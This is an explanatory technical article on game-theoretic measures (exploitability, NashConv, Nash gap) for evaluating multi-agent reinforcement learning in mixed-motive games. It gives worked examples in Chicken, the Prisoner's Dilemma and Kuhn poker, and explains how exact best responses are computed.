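# Exploitability and Nash-gap measures for multi-agent AI in mixed-motive games

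## Games, best responses and equilibrium

Exploitability and the Nash gap are game-theoretic measures of how far a set of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. To calculate such a measure, an evaluator works out how much each agent would gain by switching to its best available strategy while the others keep theirs, then combines the gains into a single number. NashConv, for example, is their sum. The number is zero exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, researchers commonly use such measures to track whether a training method is approaching equilibrium, as Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues explain in *OpenSpiel* (2019), their guide to a software library of games and learning algorithms.

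Exploitability and the Nash gap are easiest to interpret in games such as two-player poker, where one side wins what the other loses. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, as when agents negotiate, share a road or draw on a common resource.

### Players, payoffs and strategies

The players of a game are those who make the choices, such as people, firms or computer programs. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave each player a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function, which assigns that player a number for every combination of strategies, one per player. The payoff represents everything the player cares about in the outcome. For a reinforcement learning agent, it is usually the total reward the agent collects over the whole game.

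Chicken is a standard example. Two drivers head straight towards each other, and each has two pure strategies, to swerve or to drive on. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy that gives each pure strategy a probability. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, mention an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs. Payoffs then become expected payoffs. If Row tosses a fair coin between its two options while Column drives on, Row expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and Column expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

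A strategy profile is a list with one strategy for each player. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses $s_i$ for a pure strategy from player $i$'s set $S_i$, $\sigma_i$ for a mixed strategy, and $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n)$ for a profile. The strategies of everyone except $i$ are $\sigma_{-i}$, so $u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ is player $i$'s expected payoff from playing $\sigma_i$ against them. Players randomize independently, though correlated equilibria do not require this.

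### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most while all the others keep their strategies fixed:

$$BR_i(\sigma_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\sigma_i} \, u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

In Chicken, the best response to a driver who swerves is to drive on, which earns 4 instead of 3, and the best response to a driver who drives on is to swerve, which earns 1 instead of 0. If the other driver swerves with probability $q$, swerving earns $3q + (1 - q) = 1 + 2q$ on average and driving on earns $4q$. At $q = 1/2$ both earn 2, so every strategy, pure or mixed, is a best response.

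A player can have many best responses, but at least one is always pure, as *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. This is because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, which cannot exceed the highest of those payoffs. An evaluator measuring the most an agent could earn against fixed opponents therefore only needs to search pure strategies.

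A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy in it is a best response to the strategies of the rest. In symbols, $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium if no pure strategy $t$ would earn any player $i$ more than the player already gets:

$$\max_{t \in S_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}^*) \le u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Antoine Augustin Cournot used this kind of equilibrium in 1838, in his theory of competition between a small number of firms. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) gave the general definition, for games with any number of players. In Nash's terms, one strategy profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players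 can randomize over their pure strategies. His 1951 paper adds a condition that helps in finding equilibria by hand. In equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are themselves best responses, so any pure strategies it mixes must have the same expected payoff.

Training rarely ends exactly at such a point, so researchers also need a version with some slack. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone:

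$$\max_{t \in S_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) \le u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Setting ε = 0 recovers the exact definition. Because ε is measured in units of payoff, its size is hard to judge without knowing the game's payoffs. An ε of 0.1 is small in Chicken but would be large if the payoffs ranged from 0 to 0.2.

### The equilibria of two small games

Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other drives on and gets 4. Neither gains by changing, since the driver who swerves would fall to 0 by driving on, and the driver who drives on would fall to 3 by swerving. Mutual swerving gives each driver 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either could get 4 by driving on. The crash, where both drive on, is not an equilibrium either, because either driver could get 1 instead of 0 by swerving.

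In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, each driver swerves with probability 1/2. Row mixes only if its two options earn the same, which happens when Column swerves with probability 1/2, and the same holds for Column. On average, each driver earns 2 and they crash in one round out of four. There are no other equilibria, because a driver facing a pure strategy has only one best response.

The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. According to Holt and Roth, they wanted to demonstrate that an equilibrium would not necessarily predict well what people do. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis advisor, saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story about two prisoners, each with an incentive to confess. A version with round numbers looks like this:

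| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here defecting is the best response whatever the other player does. It earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating. Players never use a strictly dominated strategy in equilibrium, even as part of a mixed strategy, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player earns 1 there, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

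### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so with two players each can gain only if the other loses. In a common-interest game, which Lanctot and colleagues call "identical interest", all players receive the same payoff. In one example from Nash's 1951 paper, two players each pick one of two options, and both get 1 if the picks match and −10 if they do not.

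Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. Many authors call them general-sum games, although strictly that term places no restriction on the payoffs and so also covers zero-sum and common-interest games. In Chicken, the payoffs add up to 6 if both drivers swerve, 5 if one does and 0 if neither does. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to give way.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, as Nash noted in 1950. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that if Row takes its strategy from one equilibrium and Column from another, the result is still an equilibrium. Other games can lack both properties. In Chicken, Column earns 4, 1 or 2 depending on the equilibrium, and the players crash if Row follows the equilibrium in which it drives on while Column follows the one in which Column does. Interchangeability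 can fail even when the players share the same interests. In the matching game, two players who each follow a different pure equilibrium lose 10 apiece. Outside two-player zero-sum games, it may therefore be misleading to credit a single agent with "an equilibrium strategy", because whether the strategy is any good depends on which equilibrium the others are playing.

### Tables, trees and shared states

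The payoff table is called the normal form of a game. It suits games in which the players each choose once, at the same time, and it can include more than two players. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) gave language models the roles of an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in an environmental policy game. Each role had two actions, so the table had 2⁴ = 16 profiles, each with four payoffs. Often the payoffs can't be written down in advance, so researchers estimate them by running combinations of strategies in a simulator. Wellman and colleagues call the resulting table an empirical game.

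Game theorists represent games with several moves and hidden information as a tree, called the extensive form. Every branch is a move by a player or by chance, such as a deal of cards, and every endpoint gives a payoff for each player. Points in the tree that look identical to the player who has to move form one information state, and the player must use the same action probabilities at all of them. In Kuhn poker, a toy version with three cards, a player who holds the queen does not know whether the opponent holds the jack or the king, so both cases belong to the same information state. A tree can also represent simultaneous moves. For rock-paper-scissors, Lanctot and colleagues suggest imagining that the first player writes its move on a piece of paper and lays it face down before the second player does the same. Negotiations are a mixed-motive case, and *Combining Tree-Search, Generative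 Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the bargaining game "Deal or No Deal" as its illustration.

A pure strategy in a game tree specifies an action for every information state in which the player might have to move, including states that never arise in play.

In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, players act in a shared state, such as the positions of all players and objects on a map. At each step, all players choose actions simultaneously. Each player receives a reward that depends on the state and the joint action, which also determine the probabilities of the next state. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) credits the framework to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994), among others. A strategy in a Markov game is usually called a policy, which is a rule that picks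 an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state.

Gathering and Wolfpack, from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), are mixed-motive Markov games. In Gathering, agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play. An experimenter can reduce such a game to a two-by-two table by sorting policies into cooperative and defecting ones and measuring the payoffs for each pairing. Both games can yield a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they are not equivalent as Markov games, which also involve events over time that the table leaves out.

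*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) states that a Markov game with a fixed number of steps can in principle be written as a complete normal-form table, in which each action is a whole policy, including policies that depend on past events. Game trees can be converted the same way, so one definition of equilibrium covers normal-form games, trees and Markov games. A best response in a tree or a Markov game is the best whole policy against the other players' policies. The table can be large even for a small game. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, each player has six information states with two actions in each, so each player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies and the table has 4,096 cells.

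### Why evaluators ask about equilibrium

In any profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one player can benefit by deviating, which gives that agent or its operator a reason to change the agent's behaviour. If the agent is still learning, or if its operator tunes it for better results, the behaviour an evaluator measured may not last. Holt and Roth describe an equilibrium as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all players announced theirs at the same time. They also note that anyone who advises all the players and recommends something other than an equilibrium gives at least one of them bad advice, assuming the others follow theirs.

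Equilibrium can also serve as a baseline for monitoring. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests observed play against the null hypothesis that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium can be an undesirable outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium and mutual cooperation is not. Manoranjan and Gaikwad state that they use equilibrium to test whether behaviour fits the incentives, not whether it is desirable. In 12 of their scenarios, the payoffs made a polluting outcome the equilibrium. Models given a description of their role's identity and motives almost never reached it, even with the complete payoff table in the prompt. This can count as a strategic failure even though the pollution is undesirable.

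People, too, often cooperate to some extent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both in the first experiment and in many since. In Holt and Roth's view, equilibrium analysis helps by explaining why this cooperation is so hard to sustain, because each player can always gain by abandoning it.

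## From deviation gains to one number

Exploitability, NashConv and the Nash gap all start from each player's deviation gain, which is what the player would earn from a best response minus what it earns in the profile:

$$\delta_i(\sigma) = \max_{t \in S_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

Lanctot and colleagues use the symbol δ in the OpenSpiel guide. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, call the same quantity the player's regret. They study games with continuous actions, such as choosing an amount of money or a position in space, where a player may be able to get closer and closer to some payoff without having a strategy that reaches it. They therefore replace the maximum with a supremum, the least upper bound on the payoffs.

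Suppose that both drivers in Chicken swerve with probability 0.6. Row's payoff is then an average over four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Row's payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0.36 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Row swerves, Column drives on | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Row drives on, Column swerves | 0.24 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Both drive on | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **2.28** |

Against a driver who swerves with probability 0.6, always swerving earns 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.20 and always driving on earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.40. Driving on is the best response, so Row's deviation gain is 2.40 − 2.28 = 0.12. Column faces the same situation, so its gain is also 0.12.

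### Combining the gains

With n players there are n deviation gains, and researchers combine them by taking the largest, the sum or the average:

$$\text{NashGap}(\sigma) = \max_i \delta_i(\sigma), \qquad \text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i(\sigma), \qquad \text{average} = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\sigma)}{n}.$$

The earliest work Martin and Sandholm cite for NashConv is *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). It is about agents that learn to play well against their training partners but then do badly with others.

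In the Chicken example, the Nash gap is 0.12, NashConv is 0.24 and the average is 0.12. The largest gain equals the average only because both drivers have the same gain. If Row always swerves while Column still swerves with probability 0.6, Row earns 2.2 and could earn 2.4, while Column earns 3.4 and could earn 4. The gains are now 0.2 and 0.6, so the Nash gap is 0.6, NashConv is 0.8 and the average is 0.4.

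All three measures are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. No deviation gain can be negative, because a player's current strategy never earns more than a best response. The maximum, sum or average of the gains is therefore zero only if every gain is zero. That means every player is already playing a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Away from equilibrium, the measures can differ by up to a factor of n:

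$$\frac{\text{NashConv}(\sigma)}{n} \;\le\; \text{NashGap}(\sigma) \;\le\; \text{NashConv}(\sigma) \;\le\; n \cdot \text{NashGap}(\sigma).$$

The largest gain is at least the average, because none of the n gains exceeds it, and at most the sum, because the other gains are not negative.

The Nash gap is also the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A NashConv of ε therefore guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium, but an average gain of ε across n agents guarantees only an nε-Nash equilibrium. With ten agents, for example, the average gain is 0.05 if one agent can gain 0.5 and the other nine can gain nothing.

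The choice of measure can change which of two profiles looks closer to equilibrium. Moving from that ten-agent profile to one in which every agent can gain 0.2 lowers the Nash gap from 0.5 to 0.2 but raises NashConv from 0.5 to 2. If a single defection is enough to disrupt the system, the largest gain is probably more useful. The sum better measures the overall incentive to deviate.

The sum can also be easier to minimize. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) evaluates profiles by the largest gain but searches for equilibria by reducing the sum. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, reducing the sum brought the largest gain down to 0.0016, while trying to reduce the largest gain directly left it at 0.0236. Ganzfried attributes the difference to the sum being a smoother function. The largest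 gain usually depends on one player's incentive at a time, so a small step can lower it without reducing the other players' incentives to deviate.

### The Nikaido–Isoda function

The sum of deviation gains is much older than its use in machine learning. Martin and Sandholm derive it from the Nikaido–Isoda function, which they trace to Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*. The function takes two profiles, the current one, x, and a list of proposed replacements, y, with one replacement strategy for each player:

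$$\phi(x, y) = \sum_i \big[ u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) \big].$$

Each term gives the change in one player's payoff if that player alone adopts its replacement. Because $y_i$ appears only in player i's term, an evaluator can choose the best replacement for each player separately. Doing so for everyone gives the highest value of φ for the current profile, which is NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(x) = \sup_y \phi(x, y).$$

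In the 0.6 example, φ is 0.24 if both replacements are to drive on, and 2 × (2.20 − 2.28) = −0.16 if both are to swerve. Poorly chosen replacements can therefore make φ negative, although NashConv is never negative.

NashConv adds up gains that the players may be unable to get at the same time. Each term is one driver's gain from deviating while the other stays at 0.6. If both drivers deviated and drove on, they would crash and earn 0.

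Finding an equilibrium then means choosing a profile x for which even the best deviations y gain nothing. Martin and Sandholm describe this as a two-player zero-sum game in which one side picks the profile and the other picks the deviations. The construction works for any payoffs in the original game.

### Stability and welfare

An equilibrium can leave every player badly off, as mutual defection does in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a small gap does not mean that the players are doing well. The gap can even be largest where the players do best:

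| Profile | Row's gain | Column's gain | NashConv | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Across the three profiles, NashConv falls as total payoff falls. An evaluator who treated a smaller gap as a sign of better outcomes would therefore prefer the profile with the lowest total payoff.

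In other games, the gap may be the same for a good outcome and a bad one. In Chicken, each driver earns 3 if both always swerve and 0 if both always drive on and crash, but in either case each can gain 1 by deviating.

Researchers who care about performance therefore measure it separately. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies agents that learn by imitating expert players. Its "value gap" is the largest amount by which any player earns less than it does in the experts' profile. Its Nash gap compares each player's payoff with what that player could get by deviating from the learned profile. If the experts in a Prisoner's Dilemma defected and the learners cooperated, the value gap would be 1 − 3 = −2, an improvement for both players, while the Nash gap would be 2.

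*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) makes a similar separation. Each agent's payoff is its probability of completing a task, such as reaching a target without ever colliding. The paper tests whether agents meet their required success rates separately from whether they are in equilibrium, since converging to an equilibrium does not ensure that they meet those rates. In its version of Coins, the reported agent succeeded in about 50% of episodes, and a search for better responses found gains totaling only 0.044. In Commons Harvest, the reported agent succeeded in about 82% of episodes, but the search found gains totaling 0.206. The tasks differ, so the success rates are not directly comparable, but the results show that a high success rate does not imply a small gap.

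### What the gap guarantees in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the gap has a second meaning. Since $u_2 = -u_1$, the most that Column can gain is also the most that Row can lose when Column changes its strategy:

$$\delta_2(\sigma) = \max_t u_2(\sigma_1, t) - u_2(\sigma) = u_1(\sigma) - \min_t u_1(\sigma_1, t).$$

Column's deviation gain is thus equal to Row's vulnerability, meaning how far Row's payoff can fall below its value in the profile when the other player changes strategy. The same holds with the players swapped. Adding the two gains cancels the current payoff $u_1(\sigma)$:

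$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \max_t u_1(t, \sigma_2) - \min_t u_1(\sigma_1, t).$$

Martin and Sandholm note that this quantity is also called the duality gap. To see how it bounds losses, let v be the value of the game, the payoff that Row gets in every equilibrium. Row can guarantee itself at least v, and Column can hold Row to at most v, so v lies between the two terms:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \Big[ \max_t u_1(t, \sigma_2) - v \Big] + \Big[ v - \min_t u_1(\sigma_1, t) \Big].$$

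The second bracket is Row's shortfall, the amount by which Row's worst-case payoff falls below what an equilibrium strategy would guarantee. The first bracket is Column's shortfall. Neither is negative, so neither can exceed NashConv.

Dividing NashConv by two gives the usual exploitability measure for poker. If a program plays both seats equally often, using Row's strategy in one and Column's in the other, its average loss per game cannot exceed this exploitability against any opponent. For example, suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Always playing paper against this strategy wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, for a gain of 0.1. NashConv is therefore 0.2 and exploitability is 0.1, which is the most any opponent can win per game on average from either player.

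The same argument works if the payoffs always add up to some other constant, k. The formula that Lanctot and colleagues give subtracts k before dividing by two:

$$\text{Exploitability}(\sigma) = \frac{\max_t u_1(t, \sigma_2) + \max_t u_2(\sigma_1, t) - k}{2}.$$

Even in these games, a worst-case measure leaves out a lot about how good an agent is. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) compares a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, because both lose to a best response. The strong agent could beat almost everyone who does not know the winning line, but exploitability does not count those wins. Schmid adds that evaluators sometimes care more about results against a specific pool of opponents. Those results can fail to produce a consistent ranking, since agent A can beat B and B can beat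 C while C beats A.

### Why the guarantee fails in mixed-motive games

The zero-sum argument depends on replacing $u_2$ with $-u_1$. When the total payoff can change, that step is no longer valid. Let $w = u_1 + u_2$ be the total and let b be Column's best response. Column's gain then has two parts:

$$\delta_2(\sigma) = \underbrace{u_1(\sigma) - u_1(\sigma_1, b)}_{\text{Row's loss}} + \underbrace{w(\sigma_1, b) - w(\sigma)}_{\text{change in the total}}.$$

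In a constant-sum game, the total payoff is fixed, so Column's gain from deviating equals Row's loss. In a mixed-motive game, Row can lose much more than Column gains if the deviation shrinks the total payoff.

This happens in Chicken when both drivers swerve with probability 0.6. If Column switches to always driving on, Column's payoff rises from 2.28 to 2.40. Row then gets 1 when it swerves and 0 when it does not, so its payoff falls from 2.28 to 0.60. Row loses 1.68, which is 14 times what Column gains, because the total payoff falls by 1.56, from 4.56 to 3.00. NashConv is only 0.24, which does not indicate a loss that large. Column may also have strategies that hurt Row but are not best responses, and the gap excludes these.

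Maximin strategies, which have the best worst-case payoff, also show the difference. In two-player zero-sum games, two maximin strategies always form a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium consists of maximin strategies. Schmid points out that this does not hold in other games. In Chicken, the only maximin strategy is to always swerve, which guarantees a payoff of 1. But if both drivers swerve, each can gain 1 by driving on instead, so this pair of strategies has a NashConv of 2.

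In a zero-sum game with more than two players, one player's loss from a deviation can exceed the deviator's gain. Schmid observes that any two-player game becomes zero-sum after adding a dummy player who has no choices and receives whatever makes the payoffs add up to zero. Adding such a player to Chicken doesn't change the drivers' incentives or losses. When one driver deviates, the other driver's loss can still be far larger than the deviator's gain, because the dummy player's payoff offsets the difference.

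### One word for several quantities

Researchers disagree on what "exploitability" means outside two-player zero-sum games, and sometimes within them. Lanctot and colleagues restrict their averaged version to two-player constant-sum games and use NashConv for games in general. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, found both measures in the papers whose poker results they set out to reproduce. They converted all the results to the average, since NashConv is twice the average for the same two-player strategies.

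More recent papers on games with general payoffs or more than two players often use the maximum. The last column of the table shows the result of each convention for the Chicken profile in which Row always swerves and Column swerves with probability 0.6. The deviation gains in this profile are 0.2 and 0.6.

| Work | What it uses as exploitability | Its name for the sum | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
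| Lanctot and colleagues (OpenSpiel) | Average, for two-player constant-sum games | NashConv | 0.4, if extended to Chicken |
| Martin and Sandholm | Sum | Exploitability or NashConv | 0.8 |
| Bergerault and colleagues | Maximum, called the Nash gap | None | 0.6 |
| Ganzfried | Maximum | NashD or sum gap | 0.6 |
| Adalat and colleagues | Maximum | NashConv | 0.6 |

An "exploitability" of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 can thus refer to exactly the same behaviour.

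The baseline for measuring gains also varies. Schmid measures from the value of the game, while the other works measure from each player's payoff in the profile. In two-player zero-sum games the two methods always give the same sum, but the individual numbers can differ. Suppose Row always plays rock and Column always plays paper. Row loses 1 per game and could win 1 by switching to scissors, so its deviation gain is 2, while Column cannot improve and has a gain of 0. Measured from the game's value of 0, each strategy has a shortfall of 1, because each loses every game to a best response. Both methods give a sum of 2 and an average of 1, but the maximum is 2 when measured from the payoffs and 1 when measured from the value.

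The difference matters when comparing maxima. Ganzfried explains in a footnote that exploitability traditionally applies to two-player zero-sum games, where he takes the larger of the two shortfalls. He extends it to n players by taking the largest deviation gain. In the rock and paper example, the older definition gives 1 and the extended one gives 2. Outside two-player zero-sum games, there is generally no single game value to measure from, so only the deviation gain is available.

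### Payoff scale

Like ε, a gap is measured in units of payoff, which are often arbitrary. Multiplying all the payoffs in Chicken by 100 leaves every best response and equilibrium unchanged, but turns a deviation gain of 0.12 into 12. Only a gap of zero therefore means the same thing on every scale. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change the gap, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

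One remedy is to compare a gain with the game's payoffs. The payoffs in Chicken range from 0 to 4, so a gain of 0.12 is 3% of the range and about 5% of the 2.28 that each driver currently earns. In poker, researchers sometimes report results in milliblinds (thousandths of a forced bet) per hand, which lets readers compare games played for different stakes.

In mixed-motive games, the players' payoffs may be in different units, such as deliveries for one agent and minutes saved for another. In the Chicken profile with gains of 0.2 for Row and 0.6 for Column, multiplying only Row's payoffs by 10 raises Row's gain to 2 without changing either driver's incentives. Row replaces Column as the player with the largest gain, and NashConv rises from 0.8 to 2.6. Reporting each player's gain along with the range of that player's payoffs avoids this problem.

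The length of a game also affects the scale. In many Markov games, researchers discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step that passes. With rewards normalized at each step, Bergerault and colleagues bound the Nash gap by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.9 and 200 when γ is 0.99. A gap of 2 would be 10% of the first bound but 1% of the second.

Adalat and colleagues' scale is easier to interpret because their payoffs are probabilities. Their tolerance of 0.05 means that no agent should be able to raise its chance of success by more than five percentage points. They also show that if every episode lasts exactly H steps and the only reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies the gap by $\gamma^H$. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, a gap of 0.05 becomes about 0.018, even though the agents behave the same way.

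If episodes can end early, discounting gives an agent that succeeds sooner a higher score than one that succeeds equally often but later, so the best response to the same opponents may be different. A single multiplication then can't convert a discounted gap into a gap in success probability, so the evaluator has to measure success directly, which Adalat and colleagues note is possible by setting γ to 1.

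## Computing exact best responses and what it costs

Finding the best-response payoff is the hard part of calculating a deviation gain, because the player may have an enormous number of strategies. The search is made easier by holding the other players' strategies fixed. The deviator can then treat their actions as chance events with known probabilities, which leaves a problem with only one decision maker. The calculation uses only the deviator's own payoffs, so it works the same way whether the players' interests conflict, coincide or do both. The evaluator repeats it for each player.

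### Payoff tables

In a payoff table, the evaluator averages the payoff of each of the deviator's actions over everything the others might do. The highest average is the best-response payoff.

Suppose three agents share a server that crashes unless at least one of them does a maintenance job. Each agent gets 4 if the server stays up and 0 if it crashes, and doing the job costs 1. Agent 2 does the job with probability 0.5 and agent 3 with probability 0.2. Agent 1's payoffs are:

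| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Probability | If agent 1 does the job | If agent 1 does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it | Does it | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| Does it | Does not | 0.40 | 3 | 4 |
| Does not | Does it | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| Does not | Does not | 0.40 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **3.0** | **2.4** |

Doing the job is the best response. If agent 1 currently tosses a fair coin, it earns 2.7 and its deviation gain is 0.3.

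Computing exact best responses takes work proportional to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With n players and m actions each, the table has $m^n$ cells, and each cell holds n payoffs.

| Players | Cells with 2 actions each | Cells with 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10²⁰ |
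| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁰ |

The number of actions can also be large in games with simple rules. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a supply of coins among several battlefields. With six coins and three battlefields, there are 28 ways to do this, so a five-player game needs a table with 28⁵, or about 17 million, cells.

Some games have enough structure that computing a best response doesn't require the table. In the server example, agent 1 only needs the probability that nobody else does the job. With 50 agents, computing it means multiplying 49 numbers instead of adding up 2⁴⁹ combinations. Traffic models often allow a similar shortcut, because a driver's travel time depends on how many others take each road, not on who they are.

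### Game trees

An evaluator could turn a game tree into a table and use the same method, but the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information states. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the conventional alternative, which visits each game state only once.

1. Starting at the root, multiply the probabilities of the moves by chance and the other players that lead to each point. Leave out the deviator's own moves.
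2. At each endpoint, multiply the deviator's payoff by this weight.
3. Work back towards the root. Where chance or another player moves, add the values of the branches. Where the deviator moves, add up each action's value over all the points in the information state and keep the action with the highest total.

In Kuhn poker, for example, each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. Suppose the first player always bets another chip with the king, never bets with the queen and bluffs with the jack half the time. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. It can call, which wins or loses two chips, or fold and lose one.

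| First player's card | Weight | Weighted payoff from calling | Weighted payoff from folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | 2/12 | −1/12 |
| King | 1/6 × 1 = 2/12 | −4/12 | −2/12 |
| **Total** | 3/12 | **−2/12** | **−3/12** |

Calling is better than folding by 1/12 of a chip per deal. If the first player bluffed with the jack one time in three, both totals would be −4/18 and either would be a best response. If the first player bluffed less often than that, folding would be the best response.

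The evaluator can leave the deviator's own moves out of the weights only under perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what it has seen or done. A player with perfect recall made the same earlier moves on the way to every point in an information state, so including the probabilities of those moves would multiply all the weights by the same factor and leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. Perfect recall also puts a player's information states in a fixed order, so the evaluator can work out the last choices first.

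Computing each player's exact best response takes time linear in the size of the game tree, but a tree with ten choices at each of 20 moves has 10²⁰ endpoints.

Researchers often use a more compact description called the sequence form, which represents a strategy by the probability that the player makes each possible sequence of its own moves. When the others' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, so finding a best response becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Ganzfried uses this form for three-player Kuhn poker. With a five-card deck, each player has only 40 sequences.

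### Markov games

If each of the other players in a Markov game has a policy that depends only on the current state, the evaluator can average their actions into the rules of the environment. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the deviator takes action $a_i$ is then

$$\bar P(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[ \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s) \Big] P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

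and averaging the deviator's rewards in the same way gives $\bar r(s, a_i)$. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent making decisions over time. The most the deviator can earn from each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \bar r(s, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s, a_i) \, V(s') \Big].$$

If the game has a fixed number of steps, the evaluator works backwards from the last step. Otherwise, the evaluator can start with any guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

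Suppose a player repeats the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The deviator faces just two states, one in which tit-for-tat is about to cooperate (C) and one in which it is about to defect (D):

$$V(C) = \max\{3 + \gamma V(C), \; 5 + \gamma V(D)\}, \qquad V(D) = \max\{0 + \gamma V(C), \; 1 + \gamma V(D)\}.$$

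With γ = 0.9, the solution is V(C) = 30 and V(D) = 27. Cooperating in state C earns 30, while defecting once and then playing optimally earns 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have no deviation gain. With γ = 0.5, they earn 6 each, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 6.67, so each has a deviation gain of about 0.67.

The time needed is polynomial in the number of states and joint actions. The difficulty is usually the number of states. Suppose two agents move on a 10-by-10 grid, where they can share a square and there are 20 places where an apple may or may not be present. This game has about 10 billion states, and a third agent multiplies that by 100.

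### Where exact calculation breaks down

All of these methods assume that the deviator remembers its past and that the evaluator can list the relevant states. Even when both assumptions hold, the calculation can be impractical if the game is large. Relaxing either assumption can change the problem being solved.

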